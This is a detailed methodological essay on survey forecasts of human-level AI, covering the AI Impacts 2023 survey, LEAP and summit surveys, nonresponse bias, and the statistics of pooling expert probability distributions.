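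People seem to give later dates when asked about jobs than about tasks, even when the question concerns a single job rather than all jobs. The pooled answers put the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than HLMI, although HLMI already includes every task that a surgeon or an AI researcher performs. Respondents may picture a task as a short exercise with a clear result, and a job as years of responsibility for whatever comes up. If so, the FAOL answers reflect difficulties that the HLMI respondents overlooked. People may also underrate machines whenever they picture a familiar human being at work.

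A third set of questions gave a result close to the HLMI date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues projected each answer forward at a constant rate. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers, so a constant rate should overstate the wait. But the result only weakly supports the HLMI date, because nobody knows what share of research areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

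An estimator who quotes only 2047 has picked the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. Quoting both dates shows readers more fairly how settled researchers' opinions are.

### Whether to fix the years or the probabilities

Researchers can ask for a point on a respondent's cumulative distribution in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities form, they give a probability and ask for a time, such as the number of years until there is a 50% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years form, they give a time and ask for a probability, such as the chance of HLMI within 20 years. A respondent with a definite distribution in mind would describe the same distribution either way.

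Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one form at random and kept to it throughout the survey. For HLMI, the first form asked for the years at which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the second asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two forms produced these results:

| Form | Usable answers | Wait for a 50% chance of HLMI | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 875 | 17 years | 2040 |
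| Fixed years | 837 | 34 years | 2057 |

The widely cited estimate of 2047 lies between the dates from the two question forms because Grace and colleagues averaged the curves from both. Few respondents given either form would have seen a question that naturally led to 2047 as an answer. The fixed-years form also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the difference is stable.

Grace and colleagues measured the effect but did not settle its cause. Respondents may take hints from the numbers in the question. If it mentions 40 years, they may take that as a reasonable time to wait, and someone who is unsure may avoid giving a very high probability even to the last date listed. If that person answers 10%, 30% and 55%, the curve crosses 50% after about 36 years. The same person might have written 15 or 20 if asked for the number of years to an even chance.

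People can be far more sensitive to wording than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Some first saw example odds for rare events, and their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, but some still struggled with the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues had to discard answers from 206 people who said an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is logically impossible.

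This effect complicates comparisons between surveys, because many use only one form of the question. Müller and Bostrom asked for years at fixed probabilities and got 2040 for a 50% chance. In 2023, respondents who answered AI Impacts' question in that form also gave 2040, though for a stricter event. Part of the gap between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and AI Impacts' pooled 2047 therefore comes from the form of the question, rather than from researchers becoming more cautious over the decade.

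Neither form of the question is known to be more accurate. A survey that uses only one should at least report which one. Using both takes little extra work, since each form can go to a random half of the sample, and the difference between the answers measures how firmly respondents hold their views.

### LEAP's forecast of AGI

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the survey defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

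This event is easier to reach than HLMI in that it excludes physical work, lets the system fail at one task in ten, and lets it cost more than a worker's wage. It is harder in that the system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile and must exist outside a laboratory. A footnote in the same post instead describes the event as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best human performer is much harder to beat than one at the 90th percentile, so anyone who uses the result should quote the full definition.

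The median expert gave an 80% probability that the event would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert's year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. The institute's heading speaks of a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which drops the condition. Multiplying each probability by 80% restores it:

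| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The calculation combines the medians as if one person had given them all, though it may be that nobody on the panel did. 2057 is still better than 2050 for comparison with other surveys, because most of them use an unconditional 50% chance or assume only that science continues.

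The text of the institute's post gives forecasts for a milestone nearer than AGI, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public's median forecast was 2037, the experts' 2030 and the superforecasters' 2028. The text gives no AGI year for the public.

LEAP's question is also unusual in asking when more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI will exist. This means the institute does not have to decide for itself whether a vague threshold has been crossed. But a forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 and five years of argument about it should answer 2040. Forecasters must also guess how their colleagues will apply the definition, and whether the panel will come to interpret it more strictly or more loosely.

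An earlier LEAP question caused more confusion. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would choose each as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who felt sure that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario almost no chance. The blogger titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute revised its report. The AGI question is less open to this misreading because it asks for the probability of a single event, that a majority will agree.

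### What AI safety leaders expect

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees when AGI would have an even chance of existing. The summit is a small meeting for leading figures in the effort to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes. The organisers published the answers of the 59 who consented. These ranged from 2027 to 2045, with a median of 2033, and half fell between 2031 and 2036. Of the respondents, 73% thought AGI was at least as likely as not to exist by 2035.

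The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and they told respondents to consider when this would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. The definition includes physical work, which LEAP's leaves out. Several respondents said that including physical work had made their dates later, and one put the difference at one to three years. The safety leaders' definition was in this respect harder to meet than the one given to the LEAP experts, yet their median date was 17 years earlier.

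Some of the differences have the opposite effect. LEAP requires a commercial product, performance above the 90th percentile and majority agreement, which could add several years. These requirements are unlikely to add 17 years, let alone the 24 between 2033 and the unconditional 2057. Most of the gap probably comes from the two surveys asking different people.

The contrast with FAOL is even larger. The organisers borrowed AI Impacts' test for an automatable job almost word for word, but they got 2033 and AI Impacts got 2116. Between the surveys, the threshold fell from all jobs to 90% of them, more than two years of rapid progress went by, and the sample shrank from hundreds of published researchers to 59 people at an invitation-only event. Barbers, restaurant staff and builders may make up much of the last 10% of jobs. The results don't show how much each change contributed to the gap.

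People who expect AGI soon have more reason to spend their careers on its dangers. Someone who expects it in 2100 will probably choose another career and so will not be invited to the summit. Researchers who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI, who often call themselves AI ethicists, would also be missing. The organisers cautioned that their sample leans towards people who already think the risks deserve attention.

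A sample that leans towards expecting AGI soon may still be right. Its members may hold that view because they have studied the question for years, and the survey can't separate that from the effect of selection. Grace and colleagues had the same difficulty with a question about risk. Of the respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Thinking about the subject may have improved the first group's judgement, or they may have started thinking about it because they were already worried.

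Half of the safety leaders gave a year between 2031 and 2036, but this narrow range doesn't show how uncertain each of them was. Each year is the middle of one person's distribution, which may be very wide. In January 2026, for example, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance only by 2195. Fifty-nine people could each be that uncertain and still give similar middle years.

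Other groups of people with a special interest in the subject also give early dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to its previous forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. They were willing to spend time predicting benchmark scores and company revenues for the coming year, and were not selected to represent a wider profession.

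### People who do not answer

AI Impacts sent its 2023 survey invitation to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. The response rate was 15%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends this as normal for a large survey of specialists and points out that a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got only 4%. But a normal response rate doesn't make the sample representative, since the 85% who didn't respond could hold different views.

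A survey will overstate how common early dates are if researchers who expect them are more likely to answer. Suppose half of the respondents put their 50% year before 2045, and researchers with such early dates were twice as likely to answer as the rest. Then only a third of all researchers would hold the early view. Out of every 300, 100 would have early dates and 200 later ones, so if 20% of the first group and 10% of the second replied, the survey would receive 20 answers from each. If researchers with early dates were three times as likely to answer, the true share would be a quarter.

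People who give early dates may not be two or three times as likely to reply. One participant in an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, considered the same kind of correction for respondents worried about extinction and judged a threefold effect implausibly large. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people had little reason to let their views decide whether they replied. As further precautions, Grace and colleagues announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and offered every participant $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate.

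They also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Researchers in Asia were slightly under-represented, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. This under-representation would make the published date a little too late. Citation counts and years in the field had no significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI.

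These checks cover only information available online, so they can't rule out that people with strong opinions about HLMI, whether they expected it early or late, were more willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey. The best evidence against a large effect is that only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them answered because of that interest, more than 90% of the sample would remain.

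Critics have focused more on the organisers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes objections to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism, a movement that treats catastrophe from AI as a leading concern. Grace replied that views within AI Impacts vary more than outsiders suppose, and that she had written at length against the case for AI-caused extinction. The critics were mainly concerned with the survey's figures on extinction. A better objection to its dates, which Grace and colleagues raise themselves, is that the answers depend on how the question is asked.

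Sarma and colleagues warn of a more general selection effect. People who think a field is unpromising tend not to join it, so even if every AI researcher answered a survey, it would leave out those who had looked at AI, judged it unpromising and gone into another science.

### Whether building AI makes someone good at forecasting it

AI researchers know which methods work, which problems remain unsolved and what their colleagues are trying next. That knowledge should help them predict, for example, whether a system will be able to fold laundry in three years. When HLMI arrives also depends on investment, chip supply, regulation and the pace of robotics, and a specialist in one branch of machine learning may know little about any of these. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and note that subject experts in other fields have often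 forecast poorly.

Experts disagree widely, so only some of them can be right. In a 2025 LEAP survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. An average can be more accurate than most of the individual answers, provided that some are too high and others too low. If nearly all researchers share a mistaken assumption, averaging two thousand answers won't remove the error it causes.

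Superforecasters offer a partial test, because they are skilled at forecasting but don't have careers in AI. In LEAP's wave 8, their median estimate for when AGI will arrive was only three years from the experts'. The two groups might agree because they reached a sound answer independently, or because they had read the same published forecasts. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters have so far underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts have, while company leaders have been slightly too optimistic.

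Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two may be a poor guide to their accuracy about dates decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether a machine with those scores is close to being able to run a factory.

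Company staff have an advantage over academics and superforecasters because they can use models before the public does, but their salaries, shares and reputations depend on rapid progress. A survey should therefore report their answers separately, as Sacher and colleagues did for Anthropic. If their answers were pooled with those of other groups, the estimated date would depend on how many staff happened to reply.

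Expert opinion can also shift soon after a survey closes. On 10 November 2026, six months after LEAP's wave 8, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research much sooner than they had expected. They all now thought it likely that during 2027 a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

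## Turning a range of answers into one central figure

Suppose one expert gives human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 5 years, another within 20 and a third within 200. The midpoint of the range is 102.5 years, the mean is 75, the geometric mean (the cube root of 5 × 20 × 200) is about 27, and the median is 20. Depending on which figure is used, the same three answers put the central date in 2128, 2101, 2053 or 2046, counting from 2026.

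The midpoint depends only on the two most extreme answers, so it would stay at 102.5 even if a thousand more experts said 20. The mean uses every answer but gives long waits the most influence. If the third expert said 2,000 instead of 200, the mean would rise from 75 to 675 and the geometric mean from 27 to 58. The geometric mean would fall to zero if one expert thought the event had already happened, because it multiplies the answers together and that expert's wait is zero years. The median would stay at 20 even if the third expert said "never".

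For its yearly forecasting survey, the AI Futures Project takes the median of the forecasters' medians. This is quick, and a few extreme answers can't distort it. But it treats a forecaster who is nearly sure of 18 to 22 years the same as one who would accept anything from 2 to 200. To capture how sure each forecaster is, a researcher needs each person's whole probability curve.

### From three answers to a curve

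Grace and colleagues had three year-probability pairs from each respondent. They first corrected misformatted answers whose meaning was clear. When people had typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, Grace and colleagues subtracted 2023. They recorded "never" and "infinity" as 100,000,000 years.

They then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. A gamma curve has two parameters. The shape determines how long the probability stays low before it climbs, and the scale stretches the curve along the time axis. A computer tries different shapes and scales until the curve passes as close as possible to the points. For people who gave years, the median answers about HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 years would fit a person with those three answers well. It matches the 10% and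 50% points almost exactly and gives 88% at 50 years instead of 90%.

Curves are necessary because half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities, which can't be averaged directly. The fixed-years form also used different time limits for different questions, asking about HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years but about FAOL within 10, 20 and 50. Grace and colleagues say this difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and they kept it so the rounds would stay comparable. A complete curve gives a probability for every year, so researchers can average answers to different questions.

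A gamma curve can pass through any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compared the fitted curves with respondents' answers. The typical fit was acceptable, but in the worst cases the curve matched two points and was far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

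Adamczewski blames the way Grace and colleagues measured misfit. They squared the difference between the stated and fitted probabilities at each point and made the total as small as possible. A gap of ten percentage points then counts the same anywhere on the curve, although going from 50% to 60% is a modest change of opinion and going from 90% to 99.98% is a drastic one. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it is:

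−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

The log loss is smallest when q equals p, and it grows without limit as q approaches certainty while p does not. Its rise above that minimum is about 25 times as large when p is 90% and q is 99.98% as when p is 50% and q is 60%. The squared difference between p and q is almost the same in both cases.

Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points. Their design is proprietary to Adamczewski, but the curves fitted to this survey are public. Neither change made much difference to the pooled result, perhaps because most of the gamma fits were already good enough. In a panel of three experts, each curve has a third of the weight, so one bad fit could change the result a lot.

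### Four ways to pool the curves

Give each of the three experts a curve of this form, where t is the number of years from now and m is the expert's median:

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

This is a gamma curve with shape 1. The probability that the event is still to come halves every m years, so the expert with a median of 20 gives a 50% chance by year 20, 75% by year 40 and 87.5% by year 60. Pooling the three curves by four different rules gives these waits, in years:

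| Rule | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 1.9 | 20 | 347 |
| Average the years | 11 | 75 | 249 |
| Take the median | 3 | 20 | 66 |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds | 4 | 20 | 49 |

To average probabilities, pick a year and average the chances that the experts give for it:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + F₃(t)] ÷ 3

At year 20 the experts give probabilities of about 94%, 50% and 7%, which average to 50%. Grace and colleagues pooled their respondents' answers this way. The average doesn't reach 90% until year 347 because of the expert with a median of 200 years. By then the other two are practically certain that the event has happened, but this expert still gives a 30% chance that it hasn't, which averages to 10% across the three.

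Averaging years means choosing a probability and averaging the years at which the experts' curves reach it. The three curves reach 50% after 5, 20 and 200 years, so the pooled curve reaches it after 75. The median rule takes the middle of the experts' probabilities for each year. Here that is always the probability given by the expert with a median of 20 years, so the pooled curve is the same as that expert's.

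Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p ÷ (1 − p). The geometric mean of three experts' odds is the cube root of their product, and for n experts it is the nth root. The result is then converted back to a probability.

Three of the four rules put the 50% point at about 20 years, but they put the 90% point at 49, 66 and 347 years. A report that gives only the 50% point leaves out this disagreement, even though people would prepare very differently for a wait of 49 years than for one of 347.

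### When averaging years goes wrong

A few answers of "never" can raise the mean far above the median, as the 2023 survey shows. In Adamczewski's list of raw answers from the half of respondents who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was 784,000. A single "never" among about 130 answers, entered as 100,000,000 years, could produce a mean that large. Entering a billion years instead would have made the mean about ten times larger.

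Averaging probabilities avoids this, because a person who says "never" contributes a probability close to zero for every year. Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the number they entered for "never".

Even when all the answers are finite, averaging years can produce a date that nobody believes in. Imagine that one expert is almost sure of 2029–2031 and another is almost sure of 2079–2081. Averaging their years gives a curve that is almost sure of 2054–2056, which both experts think nearly impossible. Averaging their probabilities keeps both periods and gives each about 50%. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the spread of the year-averaged curve does not depend on how far apart the experts are. (A quantile is the value at which a curve reaches a given probability, so in a forecast of dates it is a year.)

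Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) show in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that both methods always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles gives a narrower curve. In the three-expert example, both pooled curves have a mean wait of 108 years, but averaging probabilities gives a standard deviation of 211 years, while averaging years gives 108.

The narrower curve is sometimes the better forecast. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging quantiles did better than averaging probabilities on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Cooke got the opposite result from 49 studies in which 530 experts estimated quantities from their own fields. The studies included 580 quantities whose true values the researchers knew, so Cooke could test whether those values fell inside the pooled ranges as often as they should. Averaged quantiles failed this test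 at the 5% significance level in 28 of the 49 studies, while averaged probabilities failed it in 2.

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, review more of these comparisons. Studies of electricity prices differ on which average is more accurate, and a study of wave heights found little difference. Taylor and Meng conclude that the choice should be based on past data in each application. They also propose a compromise between the two averages, with a setting tuned on earlier forecasts. Nobody can tune it for human-level AI, because there are no past arrival dates to test forecasts against.

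Forecasts of human-level AI look more like those in Cooke's studies than like forecasts of inflation. Economists learn every few months how wrong their forecasts were, whereas an AI researcher may never have made a similar long-range forecast whose outcome is now known. Only 26% of Cooke's experts passed the accuracy test individually. If AI researchers are similar, their individual curves are unreliable, and a pooled curve that ignores how far apart they are is likely to be overconfident. This favours Grace and colleagues' decision to average probabilities.

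Cooke's studies also tried giving more weight to experts who had done well on the questions with known answers. This weighting scored best on accuracy and informativeness combined in 40 of the 49 studies, although Cooke worked out the weights and the scores from the same questions. AI surveys could copy the method by including questions about the next year or two. The weighting might barely move the central date, though, because Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI early had predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it late.

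### When averaging probabilities goes wrong

A minority of respondents can determine the early part of a curve that averages probabilities. In the fixed-years form, half of the respondents gave FAOL a chance of 2% or less within 20 years, but the mean answer was 12.3% because a minority gave much higher figures. The average includes those figures whether the minority knows something the others don't or misread the question.

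The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* explains that averaging experts' probabilities is exactly correct when one expert has taken all the evidence into account, the others have nothing to add, and you can't tell which expert that is. Averaging is wrong when the experts have independent evidence. For example, if an event starts with a 50% chance and two experts each find separate evidence that alone lowers it to 25%, someone who has both pieces of evidence should estimate 10%, but the average stays at 25%.

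AI researchers mostly read the same papers and try the same models, so their evidence overlaps heavily. If two thousand of them each give a 25% chance, they don't have two thousand separate reasons for doubt. Their disagreements probably come more from how they interpret the evidence, so their situation is closer to the case of one good expert among several.

Averaging probabilities also gives too wide a curve when every expert is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Taylor and Meng describe a remedy called trimming, in which the researcher drops some of the curves before averaging. Dropping the outermost curves corrects an average that would be too wide, and dropping the innermost corrects one that would be too narrow. The researcher still has to judge which correction the forecasts need.

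### When the geometric mean of odds goes wrong

People who favour the geometric mean of odds dislike how little an average responds to very low probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, a tenth of the original estimate, the average drops only to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2% to 1.0%.

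That sensitivity is useful if the expert has good reasons for such a low figure, but it also lets one overconfident expert outweigh several cautious ones. At year 49 in the three-expert example, the experts give 99.9%, 82% and 16%. Their average is 66%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 90%, because the nearly certain expert pulls the pooled figure above both of the other estimates.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises a different objection, which applies to dates. Suppose three experts divide the future into the years before 2040, the years from 2040 to 2060, and everything later, including never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every period 32.5%, which adds up to about 97% even though one of the three must be right. Pooling the cumulative curves instead is still inconsistent, because the middle period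 gets 35% and the other two get 32.5%, even though the experts' forecasts taken together favor no period.

In the comments on the post, several people defended the rule by reporting that the geometric mean of odds and the median had both been more accurate than averaged probabilities on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. This is evidence for the rule, but each of those questions requires only one probability, and the people answering have usually had practice.

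The debate hardly matters for the 2023 survey, because the rule doesn't work on its data. At least 15% of the respondents who answered the fixed-years form of the question gave HLMI a 0% chance within ten years. A probability of zero means odds of zero, so one such answer makes the pooled probability zero regardless of the other answers. An answer of 100% likewise makes the pooled probability 100%, and if both occur the result is undefined.

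Adamczewski tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones, for example raising everything below 1% to 1%. The pooled result then depended heavily on where the limit was. With limits of about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary average of probabilities. In effect, the ordinary average treats a 1% answer much like a 10% answer. Adamczewski thinks this goes too far, since respondents were asked for their 10% and 90% years.

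### When the median goes wrong

A researcher who pools forecasts by taking the median doesn't have to choose between pooling years and pooling probabilities. Adamczewski found that both methods gave the same curve, suspected that this was a theorem, and asked readers for a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora et al., 2013) had already shown that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions.

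Hora and colleagues also found that the median is better calibrated than averaged probabilities when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. This gives little reason to prefer the median here, because AI researchers are not independent and nobody has shown that they are well calibrated about events decades away.

The median resists extreme answers, but for the same reason it doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In the three-expert example, the pooled curve would be exactly the same if the other two experts had said 19 and 21 years instead of 5 and 200, which differ by a factor of forty.

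The median can also be unstable when answers fall into two opposing groups. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 from respondents' curves, and found one large group near zero and another near 100%. If 51% of a sample are in the low group, the median is close to zero. If two people in every hundred moved to the high group, the median would jump close to 100%, while the average would rise by only about two points. The HLMI answers were less polarised, so the median is safer to use for them.

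### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey

Adamczewski changed the analysis of the 2023 survey in several ways at once. The new version treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, uses the flexible curves and pools with the median. The first two rows below use Grace and colleagues' methods, and the last uses Adamczewski's:

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
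|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: gamma curves, averaged probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL: gamma curves, averaged probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged: flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues' paper gives 2116 for a 50% chance of FAOL, six years later than the 2110 in the table. Adamczewski quotes both figures without explaining the difference. The difference may come from the software, which Adamczewski rewrote from scratch. It is small compared with the effects of the other choices, but the source for 2110 is the reanalysis, not the survey paper.

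Adamczewski rated how much each change matters and how likely it is to be an improvement:

| Change | Effect | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of individual answers | High, on how readers understand the result | Very high |
| Merge HLMI and FAOL | High, on how readers understand the result | Moderate |
| Pool with the median | High, on the numbers | Very low |
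| Use flexible curves | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

Merging the HLMI and FAOL forecasts with equal weights moved the 50% year to 2073, which lies between the two separate dates, as it must.

Using the median instead of averaging probabilities brought the 20% and 80% years closer together, as a calculation from the published figures shows. By 2110, the HLMI curve has reached 80% and the FAOL curve 50%, so their average is 65%. If Adamczewski had merged the questions but continued to average probabilities, the 80% year would therefore fall after 2110, whereas the median put it at 2103. In 2047, the HLMI curve is at 50% and the FAOL curve is above 10%, so their average is above 30%. The 20% year would therefore fall before 2047, whereas the median put it at 2048.

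As a result, the merged forecast looks more certain than either of the original forecasts. The merged curve takes 55 years to rise from a 20% to an 80% chance, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone and 792 for FAOL alone. Combining two sets of answers that differ by decades does not justify more confidence. The 2103 date also depends on using the median, the change in which Adamczewski has least confidence.

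Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use the new software for later rounds. Readers comparing a newer survey's date with 2047 should check that both analyses pooled the answers the same way.

### Whether to merge tasks and occupations

Adamczewski argues for merging mainly on the practical grounds that readers will remember one date, and that if researchers publish two, people will pick the one they like. To test this, Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but these counts suggest that publishing the dates separately has mostly spread the earlier one, for HLMI.

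He also points out that Grace and colleagues already merge answers that differ greatly. Their date of 2047 combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms of the question, which gave waits of 34 and 17 years. If averaging over that difference in wording is acceptable, the same principle allows averaging over tasks and occupations.

Unlike the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, the HLMI and FAOL questions do not ask about exactly the same event on the same assumptions. Only the HLMI question assumed undisturbed science, so the merged curve averages a conditional forecast with one that may allow for wars and bans. Based on their experience of testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest in their preprint that respondents may also have misread them. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. They may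 also have estimated when firms would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. If so, many of the FAOL answers are about a later event, and 2073 is not a date for either event.

The merged date also depends on how much weight each question gets. Fewer than half as many people answered the FAOL question as the HLMI question, and Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. Counting every answer once would give HLMI 69% of the weight and produce an earlier date. Equal weights make sense if neither wording is better. But with equal weights, adding a third wording to a future survey would change the merged date even if nobody's opinion had changed.

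The two events should nearly coincide, so the 69-year gap means that at least one set of answers is badly wrong, but logic doesn't show which wording to trust. Merging the sets will reduce the error if the HLMI answers are too early and the FAOL answers too late, but if one set is roughly right, the merged figure will be less accurate than that set.

The merged curve is therefore a reasonable choice for a headline, which would otherwise usually give only 2047. It should not replace the separate results. Someone planning for what laboratories could build without disruption can use the HLMI curve directly, but the FAOL curve shows how easily that answer changes.

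### What to report in place of a single year

Adamczewski advises against giving the 50% year alone. One short summary he recommends is that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. Readers learn much more from these two dates than from "2073", because they show that decades of waiting and a much earlier arrival are both quite possible. Both dates depend on the pooling rule, so a summary should name it.

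A pooled probability of 50% can mean that every expert is unsure, or that half are certain the event will happen and half are certain it won't. To tell these apart, readers need to see how much individual answers differ. In Adamczewski's merged analysis, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ranged from 25% to 100%.

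The band around the curve in Grace and colleagues' charts is a 95% confidence interval for the average. It shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers, not how much the researchers disagree. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because they agreed more. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

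Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot". Yet among those who gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, more than a seventh put it at 4% or less and more than a seventh at 75% or more.

The chance that the event never happens also needs its own figure. Without one, readers of a probability curve that stops at 80% have to guess whether it would ever rise further. The Forecasting Research Institute kept that chance separate from the dates in its question about AGI.

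A fair summary of the 2023 survey might read like this:

In October 2023, AI researchers who were asked about tasks gave a 20% chance that machines could do all of them better and more cheaply than people by 2031, a 50% chance by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2110, if science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations, without that condition, gave the same probabilities for 2051, 2110 and 2843. Both sets of dates come from averaging the researchers' probabilities. Combining the answers to both questions and taking the median instead gives 2048, 2073 and 2103. Individual estimates of the chance by 2048 varied widely, with a quarter of researchers below 1% and a quarter above 60%.

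This fits on the first page of a report but not in a newspaper headline. For a panel of three, a pooled figure is unnecessary, because listing the answers as "5, 20 and 200 years" takes less space than explaining how to combine them.

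## Calculating a date from brains, past progress and current trends

Forecasters can also calculate a date. They measure how far AI has come, judge how far it still has to go and assume how fast it will progress. Unlike survey respondents, who combine these inputs in their heads, they write each one down, so other people can change one and see how far the date moves.

### The share of the distance covered

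Suppose a field has covered a fraction f of the distance to human-level ability in n years at a steady pace. It covers f/n of the distance each year and has 1 − f left, so the remaining wait in years is:

n(1 − f) ÷ f

If a field has come a quarter of the way in ten years, it has 30 years to go at the same rate. The years elapsed, n, can be counted, but someone who knows the field has to estimate the fraction covered, f.

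In 2012 Robin Hanson began informally asking AI researchers with about twenty years' experience for f. They typically said that their own subfield had come 5–10% of the way in that time. The formula gives another 380 years at 5% and another 180 at 10%. Hanson's view had changed little by September 2019, when he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

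When Grace and colleagues asked the same kind of question in 2023, the answers gave a median wait of 19 years. A researcher with ten years in a field would get that result by estimating that the field had covered about a third of the distance in that time, and one with twenty years by estimating just over half.

| Share covered in 20 years | Remaining wait at the same pace |
|---|---|
| 5% | 380 years |
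| 10% | 180 years |
| 20% | 80 years |
| 35% | 37 years |
| 50% | 20 years |

The two groups differ partly because they lived through different periods. Hanson's first respondents were looking back over the 1990s and 2000s, before neural networks overtook older methods in most of the field. Many people in the 2023 survey had known only the years of fast progress that followed. The formula is also very sensitive to f when f is small. Raising f from 5% to 10% shortens the wait by 200 years, while raising it from 50% to 55% shortens it by less than four. Nobody can judge progress towards human-level vision or language finely enough to tell 5% from 10%, so estimates of "centuries" were always unreliable.

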